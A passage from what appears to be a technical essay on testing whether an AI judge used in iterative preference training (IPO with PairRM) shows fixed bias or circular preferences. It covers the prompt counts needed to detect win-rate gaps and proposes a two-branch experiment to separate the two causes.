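The comparison needs many prompts. AlpacaEval's 805 would give a developer about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 45% win rate from 50%. Distinguishing 48% from 50% with the same chance would take about 4,900. The middle rounds matter too, because the latest model might beat the first one and lose to the third.

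By this test, the published IPO results suggest a fixed bias, since PairRM preferred the newer versions throughout. But three rounds may be too few to reveal a circle. In the earlier example of Klimenko's risk-benefit formula, the original strategy loses to each of its first four successors and starts to win only at the fifth.

A judge can also be both biased and circular, so the strongest test would change only the judge. Two branches would start from the same model. One would train for many rounds on the judge's verdicts, and the other on a Bradley-Terry score fitted once to that judge's comparisons of answers from all rounds of an earlier run. The fitted score would keep a bias towards length but couldn't rank answers in a circle. If both branches declined equally on outside tests, the decline could be explained without circles. If only the branch with the original judge declined, circular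 judgment would be the likely cause, provided that the fitted score had kept the judge's bias at full strength.
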